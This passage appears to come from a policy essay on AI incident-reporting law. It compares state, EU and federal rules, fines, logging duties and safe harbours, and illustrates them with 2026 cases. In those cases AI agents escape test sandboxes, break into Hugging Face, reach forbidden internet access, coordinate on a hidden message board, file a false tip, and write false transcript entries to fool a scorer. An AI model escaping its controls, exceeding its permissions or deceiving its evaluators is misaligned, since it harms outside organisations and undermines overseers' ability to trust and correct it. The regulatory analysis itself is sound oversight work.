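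A more useful report would therefore give the number of runs searched, how they were searched, and the dates of the event, the discovery and the notice. Outsiders could check some of these dates, since the Philadelphia police have the dated tip form and Services Australia has the email that arrived at 2.42 in the morning. They normally couldn't check the date of discovery, because the only record of it belongs to the company that would be blamed for the delay.

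## Laws and proposals that require AI records and incident reports

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when to disclose the incidents of 2026. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no American federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do require some incident reports, but their laws require little log-keeping. A report gives only the company's account, so outsiders need the log to check it.

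### What three states require

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Since January 2026 it has applied to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, came later and copy much of its text. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on the same date as New York's law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

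All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The laws reserve this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident.
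- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act has a separate rule for the most capable general-purpose models:

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine | Applies from |
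|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York | As in New York | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

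The states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so.

In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from "reasonable belief", which makes it harder for a company to delay a report by continuing to investigate. OpenAI spent at least 29 days checking the facts of the Medicare breach before it told Australia. A 72-hour rule covering such a breach would have required it to send a first notice while it was still checking. But none of the three laws requires developers to search their transcripts for incidents.

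A report can be very short, since it only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California, New York and Illinois exempt these reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it also prevents customers and investors from reacting to individual reports, which leaves the fine as the main deterrent.

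### Few duties to keep logs

The state laws require developers to keep some documents, but not logs of what their models did. A developer that blacks out part of a safety document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years. Illinois also requires developers to keep the full report of each outside audit for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. A developer that deleted its transcripts every 30 days would break neither rule, although deleting them to obstruct an investigation could break other laws.

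The EU AI Act requires logging for a different group of systems, those used for purposes it calls "high-risk", such as screening job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other severe cases. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

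The high-risk logging rule would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking a test inside OpenAI. It probably would not apply to the hospital's appointment agent either. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document their testing and track serious incidents, but the Act does not specify which transcripts they must save or for how long.

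### Illinois's annual audit

From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls. Unlike voluntary AI evaluations, these audits will be a legal duty, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditor.

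The version the state Senate passed partly protects against auditors who favour the developer. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to work on the premises and restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report.

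Illinois's conditions are much weaker than those in Gujarat, where auditors were assigned at random and measurements were repeated. An Illinois auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, and regulators will have trouble noticing leniency because the developer sends them a redacted report. The law would be stronger if the state could read the full report and have someone else repeat part of the audit.

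### Hugging Face and California's threshold

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency services office, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes his office as saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

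Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition in July and reached a more cautious conclusion. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that the intrusion did not cause, which left only deception of the developer. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception. But Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and they thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show.

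The transcripts later made deception easier to argue because they contain false entries, although the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer. The question of catastrophic risk is no easier to answer than before. Snow's reading is probably right, but the analysis exposes a flaw in the rule. A company may need a long investigation to establish deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, yet a report is meant to start such an investigation.

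The threshold is high enough to exclude almost everything that companies disclosed in 2026. Fischer and Presta say no breakout so far has clearly met it. California might therefore have received no reports about the German wiki, the break-ins during Anthropic's tests or the Medicare portal even if every developer had obeyed SB 53. A lack of reports could also mean that companies are ignoring the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

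Legislators had considered broader rules. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes to SB 53 that limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 was a compromise after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, believes it would have covered the intrusion.

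OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the intrusion the company asked California to widen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the company's suggested wording, which would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would clearly include the Hugging Face case and probably the Medicare portal case. It would exclude the false murder tip and most of the posts on the German wiki, because the agents could send them without stealing anything.

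### The European inquiry

OpenAI notified the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. The office considered the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, report no finding or fine.

The dispute is about whether OpenAI had to notify anyone. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The agents copied private code and ran commands on another company's servers, and it is debatable whether that amounts to serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report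 a serious cybersecurity breach. By notifying the AI Office, OpenAI did not necessarily accept that the law required it to.

Even if OpenAI wins that argument, the inquiry could continue. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the models adequately against cyberattacks. The AI Office can demand documents to check whether a company has done so, and it sent its first formal requests to developers on 29 August, according to Mondaq. It has not named the companies that received its questions about safety. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

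These powers come closer to checking records than the states' incident forms do, because the authority chooses the questions. But the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion, so OpenAI could contest any fine for what it did in July, though a false answer given in September would be easier to punish.

### Fines compared with revenue

The state laws also require a large developer to publish a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, faces the same fines as one that fails to report an incident. These rules cover misconduct more directly than the incident rules do, although a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising little in its framework.

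Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of how large these fines could be. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. A year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, and 3 per cent of that is about $2 billion. But the EU bases its fines on turnover in the previous financial year, when Anthropic was much smaller. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A year at that rate would bring in $5.6 billion, making the maximum fine $168 million, which is less than the company's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

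The developer in the earlier example gained $10 million by skipping a safety test that it had promised to run. Suppose it has Anthropic's revenue and the fine is its only loss. The last column shows how likely a maximum fine would have to be before skipping the test stopped paying:

| Fine | Maximum | Time Anthropic takes to earn it as revenue | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
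| California | $1 million | 8 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| EU, at the 2025 rate of revenue | $168 million | 22 hours | 6% |
| EU, at the 2026 rate of revenue | $2.04 billion | 11 days | 0.5% |

Even if California raised d, a and s in the deterrence formula to 100 per cent, with perfect logs and prosecutions that always succeeded, the developer would still come out $9 million ahead. California's original maximum fine of $10 million would only have cancelled the gain. New York also began with higher maximum fines, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

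The states set fines per violation, so a developer that hid ten incidents would risk up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. The EU's figures are also upper limits, and a regulator rarely starts with the maximum. A 6 per cent chance of the full fine could be hard to achieve if the AI Office has to establish a breach from records that the company controls and may not have kept.

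OpenAI could also lose more than the fine. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, and the expense and publicity of a case could cost the company far more than $1 million. A company that sells in Europe also faces the threat that officials will restrict its model, which resembles a browser maker's threat to exclude a certificate authority. The European threat is less certain to be carried out, because officials may hesitate to take away a product that many European businesses use.

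Employees can raise the chance that misconduct is detected. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a senior colleague about a violation or a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law does not offer rewards like those that helped expose corporate fraud. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators also removed contractors from its protections.

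### Federal guidance on control incidents

In October 2026 the federal agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices that cover much more than the state laws. The guidance, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), centres on the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An event can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent was then not the primary source of the problem.

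A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one. If an agent found a way out of its sandbox and described it in its reasoning, but the run ended before it could use it, that would probably be a near miss. If the agent used the route to reach the internet, which was forbidden, that would be a control incident. OpenAI's agents had done this by late May, so under this definition the company would have had an incident to report weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

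Under the guidance, developers should also preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A developer following the guidance in July would have copied the agents' message board before rebuilding the package store, and worked out why the agents were using it before testing them again.

Developers should also keep tamper-resistant logs, which are hard to change, whereas a hash chain only reveals a change afterwards. These logs would help against an agent that tries to rewrite its own transcript, but less against a company that controls the machines.

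The federal guidance is voluntary and adds no fines, but a developer that ignored it could have more trouble defending itself in a negligence case. The White House's task force on advanced AI has also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Because the accord is an agreement rather than a statute, a company that skipped an audit would not automatically be fined. But if it publicly claimed to be carrying out the audits, it might violate California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The accord's value therefore depends partly on how precisely each company describes what it is doing.

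### A confidential exchange or a stronger duty

Two proposals would get more information out of developers in different ways. One, called SAFE, is a confidential exchange for AI incidents modelled on the reports that pilots send to NASA. The other is a set of seven recommendations in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which the research organisation published in September 2026. It asks governments to:

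- extend compulsory reports to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly from some penalties
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry

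A confidential exchange would be most useful for spreading warnings. If such an exchange had passed on what OpenAI staff saw in May, without naming the company or requiring anyone to admit fault, Anthropic could have checked its own tests in June instead of late July.

Such an exchange would do little about a company that knows of a problem and carries on. Other developers could learn from it that agents had escaped from a sandbox, but nobody could demand an explanation for the 27 June decision to let OpenAI's run continue. Under GovAI's plan, an independent investigator with preserved data could have asked what the on-call staff knew, a question that OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation. The investigator could also have checked the company's account against that data, whereas NASA destroys the original reports to protect pilots.

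GovAI's first recommendation is the most debatable. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague duties can produce superficial compliance and overwhelm regulators with poor reports. An AI developer may run millions of tests, and if each blocked attempt to open a web page counted as a near miss, the reports would be useless. A narrower duty could cover only near misses in which an agent got past at least one working safeguard, and developers could report the less serious ones in a quarterly summary. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies group and anonymise some reports, so that the law does not punish the companies that look hardest for incidents.

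The two proposals could work together. Engineers could send early warnings to a confidential exchange, while the company would still have to preserve logs and report serious cases to a regulator. The exchange should not hold the only copy of the evidence.

### When a candid report becomes evidence

The argument for safe harbours is that a good incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer notes that such a report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Another developer needs this information to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor also needs it to prove negligence. A company's lawyers will therefore advise it to write less. They may also discourage engineers from investigating, so that there are no findings for anyone to demand.

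Immunity would remove this fear, but it would also remove part of the reason to behave well. Suppose that a company has knowingly broken a safety promise and an incident has followed. If it reports the case, it expects to pay $30 million in claims and fines. If it hides the case and someone exposes it, it expects to lose $100 million. The table compares three policies, with invented figures:

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | What the company does | Expected cost of an incident |
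|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour, 10% chance of exposure | $30 million | $10 million | Hides it | $10 million |
| Safe harbour, 10% chance of exposure | $5 million | $10 million | Reports it | $5 million |
| No safe harbour, 40% chance of exposure | $30 million | $40 million | Reports it | $30 million |

The safe harbour produces a report that the company would otherwise have withheld, but it halves the amount the company expected to pay when it decided to break its promise. Better detection produces the same report and triples that amount. But raising the chance of exposure from 10 to 40 per cent requires auditors, preserved logs and protected employees, whereas a legislature can create a safe harbour with a few lines of text.

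The loss of deterrence matters much less when a violation is an honest accident. This is a reason to protect only inadvertent violations, as American aviation law does, but these are harder to distinguish from deliberate ones in AI. For example, only OpenAI's internal messages are likely to show whether the decision of 27 June was a misunderstanding or a risk taken knowingly. A company should therefore have to preserve such messages and the related transcripts before it can claim protection.

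The other objection to full immunity is that it could leave victims without compensation. If the hospital's supplier reports that a manager switched off the approval step, the hospital still has to pay for the lost appointments. A narrower safe harbour could stop the hospital's lawyers from using the report itself in court but leave them free to demand the original log and question the manager. The supplier could then write frankly for the regulator without escaping the claim. It would still take some risk, since a regulator might use the report to decide where to look, but it would have run much the same risk if the hospital had sued and obtained the log.

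A safe harbour should also depend on when the company reports. A company that confesses just before a newspaper publishes the story tells the public little that it would not have learned anyway. The safe harbour could exclude reports made after the company knows that an outsider has found the incident. Under that rule, OpenAI could have earned protection by reporting the agents' message board in May or June, but not by announcing its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
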